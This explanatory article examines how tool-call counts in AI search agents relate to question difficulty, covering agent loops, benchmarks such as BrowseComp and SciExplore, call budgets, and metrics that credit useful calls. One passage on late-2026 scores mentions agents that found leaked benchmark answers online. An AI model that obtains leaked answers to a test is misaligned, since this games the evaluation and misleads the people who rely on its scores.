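# Tool-call counts as a measure of question difficulty and search effort in AI agents

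## Search agents, multi-hop questions and tool calls

A search agent is a large language model that answers questions using outside tools, usually a search engine and a way to read web pages. Each request to a tool is a tool call, so one search query counts as one call and opening one page counts as another. Easy questions take a few calls, while hard ones can take dozens and sometimes more than a hundred. Researchers log and cap the number of calls, and they often treat it as a sign of how hard the question was.

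### The agent loop and its tools

Most search agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning" and "acting". The model receives the question and a description of its tools, writes some reasoning, and then calls a tool. The software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes more. The model keeps reasoning and making calls this way until it writes an answer instead of a call. One round of reasoning, acting and reading the result is a turn, which may include several calls. The full record of one attempt, from question to answer, is a trajectory.

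Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, an open project that generates search trajectories for training smaller models, put the loop in symbols. At step *t* the model produces a piece of reasoning *r*ₜ and an action *a*ₜ, which it draws from a probability distribution π that depends on the whole history *H* so far:

*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ ~ π( · | *H*ₜ₋₁)

The tool returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the triplet (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) joins the history. The last action, *a*_T, is the answer, so a trajectory of *T* steps with one call per step contains *T* − 1 tool calls. The model samples its actions, so two attempts at the same question can follow different routes and use different numbers of calls. Each action also depends on the whole history, so a misleading page early on can misdirect the rest of the run. The model ends the run by answering, unless a limit stops it first.

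Li and colleagues gave their agent three tools, and most of the field uses similar ones. *Search* takes a query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short excerpt. *Open* fetches the full text of one page. *Find* locates an exact string in the open page, like a browser's find command.

An agent's tools affect both its accuracy and the number of calls it makes. Li and colleagues ran one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions, and changed only which tools it had. With search alone, it answered 43.9% correctly and made about 71 calls per question. Adding *open* raised accuracy to 56.4% and cut the calls to about 54. With all three tools, it reached 62.2% on about 50 calls. An agent that sees only excerpts probably has to keep rewording its query to find one that contains the right line.

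### Multi-hop questions, from HotpotQA to BrowseComp

A multi-hop question requires an agent to join several facts, and each fact it has to find is a hop. An invented example is "In what year did the oldest bridge open in the birthplace of the composer of the opera *The Salt Road*?" No single page is likely to answer this, so the agent needs three hops: who composed the opera, where that person was born, and when the town's oldest bridge opened.

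If nothing goes wrong, the agent might answer this three-hop question in five calls. It searches for the opera's title and finds the composer's name, Ilse Marand, in an excerpt. It then searches for Marand, opens a biography and uses *find* to jump to the word "born", where it learns that the composer was born in the town of Orsbeck. Finally, it searches for the oldest bridge in Orsbeck and reads the year in an excerpt.

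Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseComp-Plus* that HotpotQA, an older multi-hop test set from 2018, goes only two hops deep and draws only on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues similarly complain that an agent can answer most questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 2020, within two to five retrieval steps, and that the evidence sits in clear, well-structured pages with dense links between them. When nearly every question takes two to five steps, the number of steps does little to distinguish hard questions from easy ones. For longer searches, Li and colleagues used MiroVerse, where even a strong model often needed dozens of calls and a substantial minority of questions took more than 100.

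BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, went much further in that direction. It contains 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find, for people as well as for models. Its questions leave out the starting point. In that style, the invented question would read: "A composer who had trained as a pharmacist wrote a single opera, which closed after two nights. In what year did the oldest bridge open in the town where this composer was born?" The chain of facts is the same, but there is no longer a name to search for, so the agent has to guess at candidates and test each against the clues, without knowing how many there are.

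Chen and colleagues work through a real question, which asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that touches on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is a text on the science of bread. Thousands of publications fit any one of these clues, but only one fits them all. A reader who knows the title can confirm it from three web pages. The clues all describe the same publication rather than forming a chain, so "number of hops" is a less precise idea here than it was for the bridge in Orsbeck.

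BrowseComp runs on the live web, which makes controlled experiments difficult. Pages change and disappear, and commercial search engines do not disclose how they rank results. When an agent fails, it is hard to tell whether it searched badly or the evidence was gone. BrowseComp-Plus addresses this by using a fixed set of documents.

To build it, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question together with its answer, and asked for web pages that support every clue. The model returned nothing usable for 124 questions. The team dropped another 137 because at least one of the cited pages failed to download. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005, marking the passages that justify each clue, and 830 questions passed.

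The team also added distractors to make the evidence harder to pick out. They had a model split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent those to a Google search service and kept the results. The finished collection holds 100,195 documents. An average question has 6.1 documents that support its clues, and 2.9 of these are gold documents, which state or imply the answer. The selection probably favors questions with well-documented answers, because the team dropped a question if neither o3 nor the annotators could assemble its evidence even when given the answer.

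### BrowseComp scores in late 2026

Scores on the original BrowseComp have climbed quickly. In December 2025, Google called 59.2% a high result for its research agent in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*. OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro the same month, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. By September 2026, the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* showed 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer entries in LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* tracker include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 92.1% and Meituan's LongCat-2.5 at 91.9%. The highest score is 93.6%, which Anthropic reached by having ten copies of Claude Opus 5 work together on each question.

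It would be a mistake to read these numbers as a ranking of models. Each comes from a different harness, the software that supplies the tools, sets the limits and handles the context when it grows too long. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses:

| Model | One set-up | Another set-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (pre-release) | single agent: 90.5% | team of ten agents: 93.6% | Anthropic |
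| Claude Mythos 5 | single agent: 88.0% | several agents: 93.3% | Steel.dev |
| Kimi K3 | full history in context: 90.4% | condensed history: 91.2% | Steel.dev |
| Qwen3.5-397B | folded history: 69.0% | discarded history: 78.6% | Steel.dev |

Qwen3.5's gap of nearly ten points comes entirely from how the harness handles old search results. Kimi K3's gap may be due to chance, since a score near 91% on 1,266 questions has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. For the same reason, the order of the top few single models means very little.

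The search engine and the permitted length of a run vary too. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, tested four models with four search providers and several limits on the number of turns. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and 25 turns. Moonshot allowed Kimi K3.1 Pro up to 500 steps, and Meituan allowed LongCat-2.5 up to 1,024 rounds. An agent may use far less than these limits allow.

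Answers to a public test can also leak. Anthropic scanned its multi-agent runs afterwards for signs that an agent had found a leaked answer, and counted the flagged runs as wrong. Leaks would distort call counts as well as scores, because an agent that finds the answer has no reason to keep searching.

### Why researchers count calls

Li and colleagues needed 5.76 million searches to generate their trajectories. They estimate that these would have cost $5,760 from one commercial search service and $28,800 from another. They avoided this cost by running their own search engine over stored documents.

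Tool calls also take time. In *DR Tulu 2*, a project led from the Allen Institute for AI to train small research agents, Chen, Faria and colleagues note that a single attempt at a question often requires hundreds of searches. Their agent spent 186 seconds per attempt waiting for results from live web search, but only 0.8 seconds when it searched a local collection of documents.

The number of calls also limits what an agent can learn from outside. In the standard BrowseComp-Plus set-up, each search returns five results, and the agent sees only the first 512 tokens of each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ten searches therefore show it at most 50 excerpts from a collection of 100,195 documents. Anything else in its answer has to come from what the model learned in training or from its own reasoning. However, the first version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports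 that for 86.5% of the questions, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document. The agent's main difficulty is finding a query that brings that document into the top five, and this depends on the search engine as well as on the agent.

Tool calls are also easy to count, because each one passes through software that the experimenter usually controls and leaves a line in a log. Reasoning has no such natural unit, since nobody can say where one thought stops and the next begins. So papers report call counts even when search is not the main activity. For example, *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out physics research from start to finish, and its results table has columns for tool calls, steps, hours and dollars.

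That table also shows why it matters whether one counts tool calls or steps. It lists 281 tool calls and 158 steps for GPT-6.1 Sol, but 78 calls and 86 steps for GPT-6 Astra at one of its reasoning settings. An agent can make several calls in one step, which raises its call count relative to its step count, or take a step without calling a tool, which lowers it.

Suppose an agent answers one question after 8 tool calls and another after 80. If the calls are all searches at a flat price, the second question cost ten times as much to answer, but it wasn't necessarily harder. It may have involved a string of obscure facts and a vague clue that fits hundreds of candidates, or the agent may have settled on a poor query early and used 70 calls to reword it.

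## Calls allowed, calls used and calls needed

The agent that used 70 of its 80 calls to reword a poor query might have needed only ten, and its software might have allowed 300. Papers use "the number of tool calls" for all three figures.

Calls allowed, or the budget, is the largest number of tool calls an agent may make on a question. The experimenter sets it before the run. Calls used is the number the agent made in one attempt, as recorded in the log. Calls needed, which does not appear in any log, is the smallest number of calls with which a given agent can reliably reach the answer using given tools and documents.

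To make "reliably" exact, let *s*(*b*) be the agent's solve rate with a budget of *b* calls, meaning the share of repeated attempts that end in the right answer. Choose a rate *r* that counts as reliable. Calls needed is then

*N* = min { *b* : *s*(*b*) ≥ *r* }

Suppose an agent answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts with a budget of 10 calls, 60% with 20, 85% with 40 and 88% with 100. The smallest of these budgets that suffices is 40 if the standard for reliability is 80%, and 20 if it is 50%. If the standard is 90%, none of the four is enough, and perhaps no budget would be. Measuring *s*(*b*) takes many attempts at each of several budgets, so researchers mostly use estimates that are easier to obtain.

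### One question, many numbers

*N* depends on the agent, the tools and the documents as well as on the question. The invented question about the oldest bridge in Orsbeck took five calls, but an agent that remembers from its training where Ilse Marand was born can skip three of them. If the documents include nothing about the town's bridges, no number of searches will help an agent that doesn't already know the year.

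In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same audit of 32 receipts. All four got it right, but GPT-6.1 Sol used 14 calls, GPT-6.1 Terra 50, Kimi-K3.1-Pro 73 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 85. Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and read those, while the others ran text recognition on each receipt separately. An agent that doesn't discover that it can combine the receipts needs at least 32 calls just to read them, so the number of calls the audit needs depends on the agent.

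Authors often switch from one of these quantities to another without saying so. The abstract of *MiroThinker* (2025), a report on an open research agent from the company MiroMind, gives "up to 600 tool calls per task". This is the number of calls allowed, but the report's test settings give the limit as 600 turns. These limits differ because one turn can include several calls. In the receipt audit, for example, Terra made 50 calls in nine turns.

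The word "requires" can make calls used sound like calls needed. Chen and colleagues write in *DR Tulu 2* that a training attempt often requires hundreds of searches, but they are describing searches used, and an agent might have found the same answers with fewer. Similarly, MiroMind's follow-up report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), describes the newer model as "requiring fewer reasoning turns" than its predecessor on complex tasks. If a new model can solve the same tasks in fewer turns, the old turn count depended partly on the old model.

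*SearchSwarm* (2026) describes an agent that hands parts of a question to helper agents. It reports that the main agent called its helpers more often on questions it got wrong, and explains this by saying that harder questions "demand more rounds" of exploration. That may be true, but a failed run shows only that the agent explored too little or in the wrong way, not how much exploration the question demanded.

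### Censored runs, wasted calls and early exits

When an agent runs out of budget, its call count is censored, meaning that the log records how many calls it made before the software stopped it but not how many it would have needed. In *SearchSwarm*'s BrowseComp runs, the helpers' turn counts have a pronounced peak at 50, their limit. A helper stopped there might have finished on the next turn, much later or never. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) set a much tighter limit of ten turns and counted every longer run as a failure.

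Restarts make censoring harder to see. On a BrowseComp question, MiroThinker-1.7 is allowed up to 300 turns per attempt. If it reaches that limit without a valid answer, the software discards everything the agent has found and restarts it with only the question, up to five times. The agent can take up to 1,800 turns over six attempts. Counting only the last attempt would record a 330-turn run as 30 turns.

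Even when an agent finishes, it may have used more calls than it needed. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, found that agents made most of their tool calls on items that a reference system answered correctly without tools. MiroMind trained MiroThinker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. After training, the model called tools more often and its accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on average, but some of the extra calls added little or nothing.

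Other calls are mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that, on a task about wind and solar data, Kimi-K3 made 19 calls in a row to enlarge an image without specifying which part. Eleven of the calls failed and eight returned the whole image.

Calls that check an answer are harder to classify, because an agent may need them over many attempts even though they look superfluous in hindsight when the answer was already right. Suppose an agent makes three more calls to confirm each answer, and over many attempts this catches enough errors to raise its solve rate from 75% to 85%. If the standard is 80%, the agent needs those checks to meet it.

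Calls used can also fall below calls needed, for example when an agent gives up. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) tested two agent designs on questions about large collections of code. In one design, a planning agent delegates work to others. Longer runs with this design generally scored worse, but the very shortest runs also scored badly. Most of these had stalled before doing any real work, so their low call counts were a sign of failure rather than of easy questions.

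The other way is luck. An agent might guess after one search that the composer came from Orsbeck, look up the bridge and answer correctly. It would have used only two calls, but it could not reliably do so again.

### How many calls agents make

Published figures run from a handful of calls to several hundred, and the largest are mostly budgets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, allows 100 turns on BrowseComp-Plus, which is at the lower end of recent budgets. *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports the calls used in 1,243 failed runs by eight search agents. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a model from the company StepFun, is unusually helpful because it gives both the budget and the average number of steps used.

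| Questions | Agent | Date | Count per question | Allowed or used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | not specified | 2026 | 2–5 retrieval steps for most questions | used | Li and colleagues |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-OSS-120B, three tools | 2026 | about 50 calls on average | used | Li and colleagues |
| Long search tasks, failed runs only | eight agents | Aug 2026 | 36.7 calls on average, range 3–201 | used | *SearchAuditor* |
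| Work with documents, data and images | 27 models | Nov 2026 | averages of 15–106 calls, by model and task type | used | Liu and colleagues |
| BrowseComp, 200 questions | Step 3.5 Flash, single agent | Feb 2026 | 86 steps on average | used | *Step 3.5 Flash* |
| The same 200 questions | Step 3.5 Flash, context wiped when full | Feb 2026 | 302 steps on average | used | *Step 3.5 Flash* |
| The same 200 questions | Step 3.5 Flash, team of agents | Feb 2026 | 721 steps on average | used | *Step 3.5 Flash* |
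| Training questions | research agents | 2026 | often hundreds of searches | used | Chen and colleagues |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Jais 3 | Nov 2026 | 100 turns | allowed | *Jais 3* |
| BrowseComp | MiroThinker-1.7 | Mar 2026 | 300 turns, with up to 5 restarts | allowed | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| BrowseComp | Step 3.5 Flash | Feb 2026 | 400 steps, or 1,000 with wiping | allowed | *Step 3.5 Flash* |
| BrowseComp | MiroThinker v1.0 | Nov 2025 | 600 turns | allowed | *MiroThinker* |

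On this evidence, agents typically make a few calls per question on the older multi-hop sets. On BrowseComp-type questions, a single agent typically makes several dozen, and set-ups with restarts or teams of agents make hundreds. The single Step 3.5 Flash agent used about a fifth of its 400 allowed steps on average, so reporting the limit as its effort would overstate that effort nearly fivefold.

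The rows are useful mainly for order-of-magnitude comparisons because their units differ. Step 3.5 Flash's search tool can run several queries in one step. The *SearchAuditor* runs averaged 36.7 calls, but 57.3 operations when each request in a bundled call is counted separately. The agents in the BrowseComp rows are also much weaker than the best agents of late 2026, which may need fewer calls or may keep searching on questions where older agents gave up.

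Wiping the context raised Step 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 49.5% to 66.0%, and a team of agents reached 68.5%. StepFun suggests that wiping works by giving the model several fresh tries at the same question. If so, many of the 302 steps belong to abandoned attempts and the successful route was probably much shorter, so the total doesn't show that these questions need 300 steps or more.

Call budgets are an even poorer guide than calls used to how many calls a question needs. Between its two reports, MiroMind halved the limit on a single attempt from 600 turns to 300, while its BrowseComp score rose from 47.1% to 74.0%. With restarts included, however, the total allowance tripled from 600 turns to 1,800.

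### Estimating need from the question or a reference solution

The easiest way to estimate the calls needed is to get the estimate from the person or program that wrote the question. MiroMind generates some of its training questions by building a tree of linked facts with the answer at its root, and the depth of the tree sets the number of hops. To stop an agent from skipping part of the tree, the generator uses only facts that connect neighbouring entries, replaces names that might give the answer away with vaguer descriptions, and rejects a description if a language model can identify the original name from it directly.

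This estimate is available before any agent has run, but it counts facts rather than calls. One page may supply two facts, while an agent may need thirty searches to identify what one vague description refers to. MiroMind supplements depth by running search agents of varying strength on the finished questions, then putting the questions that weaker agents can solve into the earlier stages of training.

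A reference trajectory, a worked solution recorded step by step, comes closer because it consists of actual tool calls. Liu and colleagues built one for each task and replayed it to confirm it worked. They treat its length as a baseline that an agent may beat, and some agents find a better solution. In one task, the reference solution had to search for two unknown columns of data at once. GPT-6 Astra first worked out one more relation, so it had to search for only one unknown, and it recovered the same rule.

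A reference solution is limited because it records only one solver's route. Kim and colleagues found that GTA, a 2024 test set in which agents use tools to answer questions with images, gives only one reference trajectory per question even when several are valid. The length of one worked solution also does not measure how often a given agent could carry it out.

### The cheapest successful run

Another approach is to run many attempts at a task and keep the shortest successful one. *ToolCUA* (2026) studies an agent that operates a computer through both the screen and tool calls. For each task where tools help, it pooled the runs of every model tested and kept the shortest successful run that included a tool call, then averaged the lengths of these runs. The paper's own agent used an average of 2.11 calls on its successful runs of such tasks, close to that average.

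A successful run proves that its number of calls can be enough, which neither the writer's chain nor a budget can do. But the minimum across successful runs doesn't show that the agent can answer reliably with that many calls. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of guessing the answer after three calls. The chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, in 20 attempts and over 99% in 100. The estimate therefore tends to fall as researchers collect more runs, even though neither the question nor the agent has changed.

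Pooling results across models adds another problem, because one model may use a shortcut that another can't. In the receipt audit, the pooled minimum would be Sol's 14 calls, which is weak evidence of how many DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs. The method also gives no estimate for a task that no model solves. Liu and colleagues tested 27 models on 191 tasks, and seven tasks remained unsolved.

### Crediting the calls that supplied evidence

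The most detailed estimate comes from checking each call in a run and counting only those that contributed to the result. Liu and colleagues built the TAE-Bench benchmark for this purpose. Its tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code, so most are not web searches. In 148 routine tasks, the agent follows stated rules, such as applying a reimbursement policy to receipts. In the other 43, which the team calls strategy tasks, the agent must work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar the hours in a spreadsheet are based on. All 27 models used the same software and tools.

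For each task, three people independently worked out a full solution. The team pooled the facts, rules and intermediate results from these solutions, traced each to its source, and worked backwards from the required result to fill gaps. This produced an evidence graph, in which each node is a claim with an automatic check for whether a call has established it, and each link shows that one claim supports another. In an expense audit, for example, the contents of a receipt and the policy's rule on alcohol both support the node that classifies the expense as alcohol. The 191 graphs contain 11,846 nodes, or about 62 per task.

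The scoring program then labels every call in a run except the final submission:

1. A call that fails is an error, and an exact copy of an earlier successful call is a repeat. Neither earns credit.
2. Any other call earns credit if it is the first to establish at least one node. Finding the same fact again by another route earns nothing.
3. A call that established no node can still earn credit for preparation, if a credited call made use of what it produced. Writing a script counts, for example, if running the script yields new evidence.
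4. Everything left over is redundant.

A run's credited share is *U*/*T*, where *T* is the number of calls in the run and *U* is the number that earn credit. Liu and colleagues average this share over each model's successful runs. On routine tasks, it ranged from 37.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 81.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Every model had a lower share on strategy tasks, where the range was from 22.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 60.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. So even in successful runs, a large part of the calls often supplied no new evidence that counted under the graph.

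A comparison of two models from Xiaomi suggests that credited calls may track the task better than total calls do. On the 102 tasks that both solved, MiMo-V2.6-Pro used 28.5 calls on average and MiMo-V2.6-Flash used 33.1. Their credited calls were almost equal, at 14.8 for Pro and 15.2 for Flash. Most of the difference in total calls came from redundant calls, and errors and exact repeats accounted for only 7.7% of it. The comparison covers one pair of closely related models, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

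A call that rules out a wrong candidate may be useful, but it gets no credit unless the graph's builders foresaw it and included a node for it. In a geometry task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro built several candidate shapes, compared them with the picture and submitted the right one after 35 calls. Only eight of those calls got credit, though some of the other 27 probably helped to narrow the choice. The lower shares of credited calls on strategy tasks may therefore reflect useful exploration as well as waste. Credit can also overstate a call's usefulness, because a match shows that the evidence appeared in a tool's output, not that the agent used it.

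Kim and colleagues use a language model as a judge instead of building graphs. The judge receives the agent's final answer and a list of every tool call with its input and result. It picks the smallest set of results from which the answer follows, and the agent's efficiency is the size of that set divided by the number of results collected. They tested the method by adding unnecessary steps to trajectories that had none. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled about 95% of steps correctly, compared with 70% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

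Kim and colleagues then applied this measure to nine models on GTA, averaging the verdicts of four judges. In Claude Sonnet 4's runs, 93.5% of the tool results were judged necessary when the run succeeded and 88.4% when it failed. The figures were 93.3% and 84.9% for GPT-4.1, 56.2% and 45.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and almost equal for Llama-3.3-70B, at 77.8% and 77.2%. Kim and colleagues infer that the more unnecessary tools an agent uses, the less likely it is to succeed. The results are consistent with that, but harder questions could cause both the extra calls and the failures.

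The figures for failed runs are uncertain because it is unclear what "necessary" means when the final answer is wrong. Mistral-7B got no answers right, yet about 95% of its calls were judged necessary, apparently because it tended to stop when it could not proceed. The judges also disagreed about weaker agents. For the successful runs of Llama-3.1-8B, their estimates of the necessary share ranged from 46% to 74%.

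The high shares of useful calls for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 don't show that these agents waste less than the newer models in TAE-Bench, because GTA runs had to finish within ten turns and the two methods define a useful call differently. Both methods also score an agent's calls only within the approach it chose, so an agent that reads 32 receipts one at a time can earn full credit for every reading, even though four combined sheets would have been enough.

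Crediting calls also relies on hindsight. In the BrowseComp question about the text on the science of bread, an agent that starts from the clues has to try other publications first, without knowing which searches will be unnecessary. A successful run may therefore have far fewer credited calls than the agent would need to find the answer reliably.

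## Why the number of hops does not fix the number of calls

In the bread question, an agent needs extra calls to rule out the wrong publications, but these calls add no hops. The number of calls depends on the number of hops, but also on how hard each link is to find, how many links are on the same page, and what the model already knows.

### One chain, many call counts

A longer version of the invented opera question has four hops: "Who designed the oldest bridge in the birthplace of the composer of the opera *The Salt Road*?" The agent must find the composer, the birthplace, the bridge and the designer. It always has a name to search for, so four calls are enough if each search succeeds on the first try. Two may be enough if the opera's page gives the composer's birthplace, Orsbeck, and a page about Orsbeck names both the oldest bridge and its designer.

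Now suppose the question leaves out the title and describes the composer as a trained pharmacist whose only opera closed after two nights. Say that 40 composers trained as pharmacists, and that the agent can find out about the two nights only by opening each composer's biography, at one call each. If it goes through them in random order, the right one is equally likely to be in any position from first to fortieth. The average number of checks is

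(1 + 2 + … + 40) / 40 = (40 + 1) / 2 = 20.5

Three hops remain after that, so the agent makes 23.5 calls on average. If the question also names the conservatory where the composer taught, and only five of the 40 taught there, the average falls to (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 checks, or 6 calls in all, though the question still has four hops. A two-hop question that starts from the same 40 candidates would take 21.5 calls on average, more than five times as many as the four-hop question that names the opera.

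These are averages, and single runs vary widely. With 40 candidates, a run can take anywhere from 4 to 43 calls, depending on how early the agent tries the right one. To succeed in 80% of attempts, the agent needs a budget of 35 calls, enough to check 32 of the 40 candidates and complete the three remaining hops. With five candidates, it needs 7 calls.

Checking a candidate can also take more than one call. If the only clue that identifies the right composer is about the bridge's designer, the agent has to follow the whole chain for each candidate it checks, and the average rises to 20.5 × 4 = 82 calls.

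The agent can search for the conservatory, but the two nights only help it confirm a composer it has already found. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scientific search tasks, deliberately uses clues of the second kind. One task asks for the first author of a paper that developed "a coupling method", appeared after 2015, has more than 50 references and shows five spectra in its sixth figure. A search engine is unlikely to find a paper by the number of spectra in a figure, but a reader who has the paper open can count them in seconds.

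Real agents rarely check candidates in random order. They often start with the ones that seem most likely, and one search may rule out several at once. The calculation is therefore more useful for explaining why counts differ than for predicting them.

### Hops and accuracy in SciExplore

SciExplore, published in July 2026, contains 103 tasks that experts wrote across more than ten scientific fields. Tang and colleagues kept a task only if annotators with search engines failed to solve it within ten minutes. In 39 of the tasks, the agent has to navigate scientific databases, such as PubChem for chemicals and UniProt for proteins. The rest involve identifying a paper from a vague description, restoring missing citations, or filling in a comparison table from many papers.

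The experts wrote the database questions backwards from the answer. They replaced the answer's name with a description, then replaced the names in that description with further descriptions, so a solver has to undo the replacements one by one. The hop analysis covers only these 39 questions, and the published percentages imply groups of four to ten questions. The table pools the results of the six systems that could search, and also shows the best performer on the database questions, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch.

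| Hops | Questions | People | Six systems with search | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 66.7% | 29.6% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 10 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 8 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 25.0% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

People did steadily worse as the number of hops rose, while the systems' scores went up and down. Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of hops "is not correlated with task difficulty" for agents. That is too strong, because the six systems answered 32% of the two- and three-hop questions correctly but only 19% of the longer ones. People's scores fell from 63% to 40%, almost the same proportional drop. There are also so few questions at each hop count that one more correct answer would raise Tongyi DeepResearch's five-hop score by 12.5 points, and a score of 25% at six hops means one right answer out of four.

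So the results suggest that the hop count is a poor way to rank individual questions for an agent. Tang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. People tend to work through a database with filters, one step at a time, while models often guess an entity from memory and then search to confirm it. The results don't show, however, that hops matter less to agents than to people.

In one of their examples, the question describes a chemical compound by its formula, a plant whose chemistry involves it, and a reaction that produces it. It then asks for the length of the mouse enzyme that catalyses the reaction. The experts had built a chain of several links, but the model recalled most of them. It recognised the reaction, named the enzyme as deoxycytidine kinase, and had only the length left to confirm.

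Tang and colleagues also found that systems that searched more tended to score higher. GPT-5.1 with a search tool averaged fewer than two searches per question and scored 21.6% overall. Three specialised research agents searched more and scored between 36.9% and 49.4%. But these systems also differ in their models and training, so the comparison can't show that extra searches caused the higher scores. The pattern also may not hold within a single system, where the longest runs may well be the failures.

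More search did not help on every type of question. On the database questions, OpenAI's research agent scored 23.1%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro without a search tool.

### When the question no longer spells out the chain

The number of hops itself depends on the wording and on the documents. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, give three ways to ask for the same man, the Australian former footballer Graham Cornes:

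- "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" This lists every link, and the agent only has to follow them in order.
- Which former footballer presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? This turns the search into a matter of narrowing down candidates, as with the pharmacist composer.
- "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" This gives no help with the route.

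On the open web, the last version is probably the easiest, because a page about Kane Cornes is likely to name his father. Song and colleagues made it hard in WebDetective, a test set that pairs 200 questions with an altered copy of Wikipedia. For each question, they removed the direct link between the starting page and the answer and found the shortest remaining route through other pages. They then hid each name along that route everywhere except on the page just before it. This question needs one hop in ordinary Wikipedia but three in the altered copy, because the agent can learn about Kane's brother Chad only from Kane's page, about Chad's stepmother Nicole only from Chad's page, and about her husband Graham only from Nicole's page.

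The agent also has to work out which links matter. The question mentions no brother or stepmother, so an agent on Kane's page can't tell from the question whether to look up Chad, a football club or a teammate. Following a wrong link adds to the number of calls but not to the number of hops.

Even questions with few hops proved difficult for agents. The questions in the first version of *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) average 2.85 hops, with 55% at two hops and 31% at three. Agents could make up to 40 tool calls per question, or about 14 per hop. The best of the 25 models, OpenAI's o3-Pro, answered 56% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 50.5%.

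Searching was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5 had all the necessary facts for 79% of the questions, either from pages it had visited or from memory, but it often failed to put them together. It isn't clear that more calls would have fixed that. The scores also don't isolate the effect of the wording, because the altered documents make searching harder. A cleaner test would give the same agent all three wordings with the same documents and compare its call counts.

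The two versions of the paper differ on how strictly the altered documents force a route. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a correct answer guaranteed that the agent had discovered the full path, but in 2026 they treat the path as a reference and accept other routes. One question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The reference route starts at the novel that inspired the song's title, then goes to a single, then to the album. An agent can instead go from the novel to the band, Belle and Sebastian, and find the album in its discography. An agent can also stop partway and remember the rest, for instance by reaching Chad's page and recalling who his father is.

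Builders of question sets can choose a chain's length in advance, as with the chains of entities used to build DeepResearch-9K, a set of questions for research agents. They have much less control over the route an agent takes.

### One citation step or two

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that distance matters. It has 1,011 multiple-choice questions about a network of computer science papers. For each question, the agent starts from one paper and follows citations to find the one or two papers that hold the answer. Those papers are either one or two citation steps from the start.

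Park and colleagues limited each run to 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points, and gave each tool a price in points. Reading a section of a paper costs 5 points, so an agent can read six sections at most. They tested 19 models and broke down the accuracy of three by distance:

| Papers needed | Citation steps | Questions | GPT-5.3 codex | DeepSeek-chat | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 90 | 94.4% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
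| One | 2 | 478 | 78.0% | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Two | 1 | 396 | 85.4% | 56.6% | 72.7% |
| Two | 2 | 47 | 80.9% | 48.9% | 70.2% |

When a single paper held the answer, the second step lowered accuracy by 16 to 20 points in all three models. The groups in this comparison are much larger than SciExplore's. When the agent needed two papers, the second step changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, which could be chance because there were only 47 such questions.

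So the number of hops is related to difficulty but doesn't fully determine it. All three models did better when they needed two papers one step away than when they needed one paper two steps away. The table also measures accuracy under a tight budget, so it shows that a second step makes failure more likely, but not how many calls the step adds.

The number of papers within reach can be much larger than the number an agent has to open. In AgentHop, an average of 311 papers lie within two citation steps of the starting paper. An agent that opened them in random order would need about 156 checks on average to find a particular one. Gemini 3 Pro made only about ten calls per question and answered 89.1% correctly, presumably because it could dismiss most of the papers from their titles and abstracts.

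Park and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of nearby papers and the difficulty of a question (a rank correlation of +0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). So the 40 in the calculation about composers should stand for the candidates that still look plausible after a quick first check, regardless of how many documents the collection holds.

### What the model already knows

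An agent made three fewer calls because it remembered where Ilse Marand was born. Remembering which composer was a pharmacist reduces the checks needed from an average of 20.5 to one. An agent that remembers who designed the bridge may make a single call to confirm it, or none.

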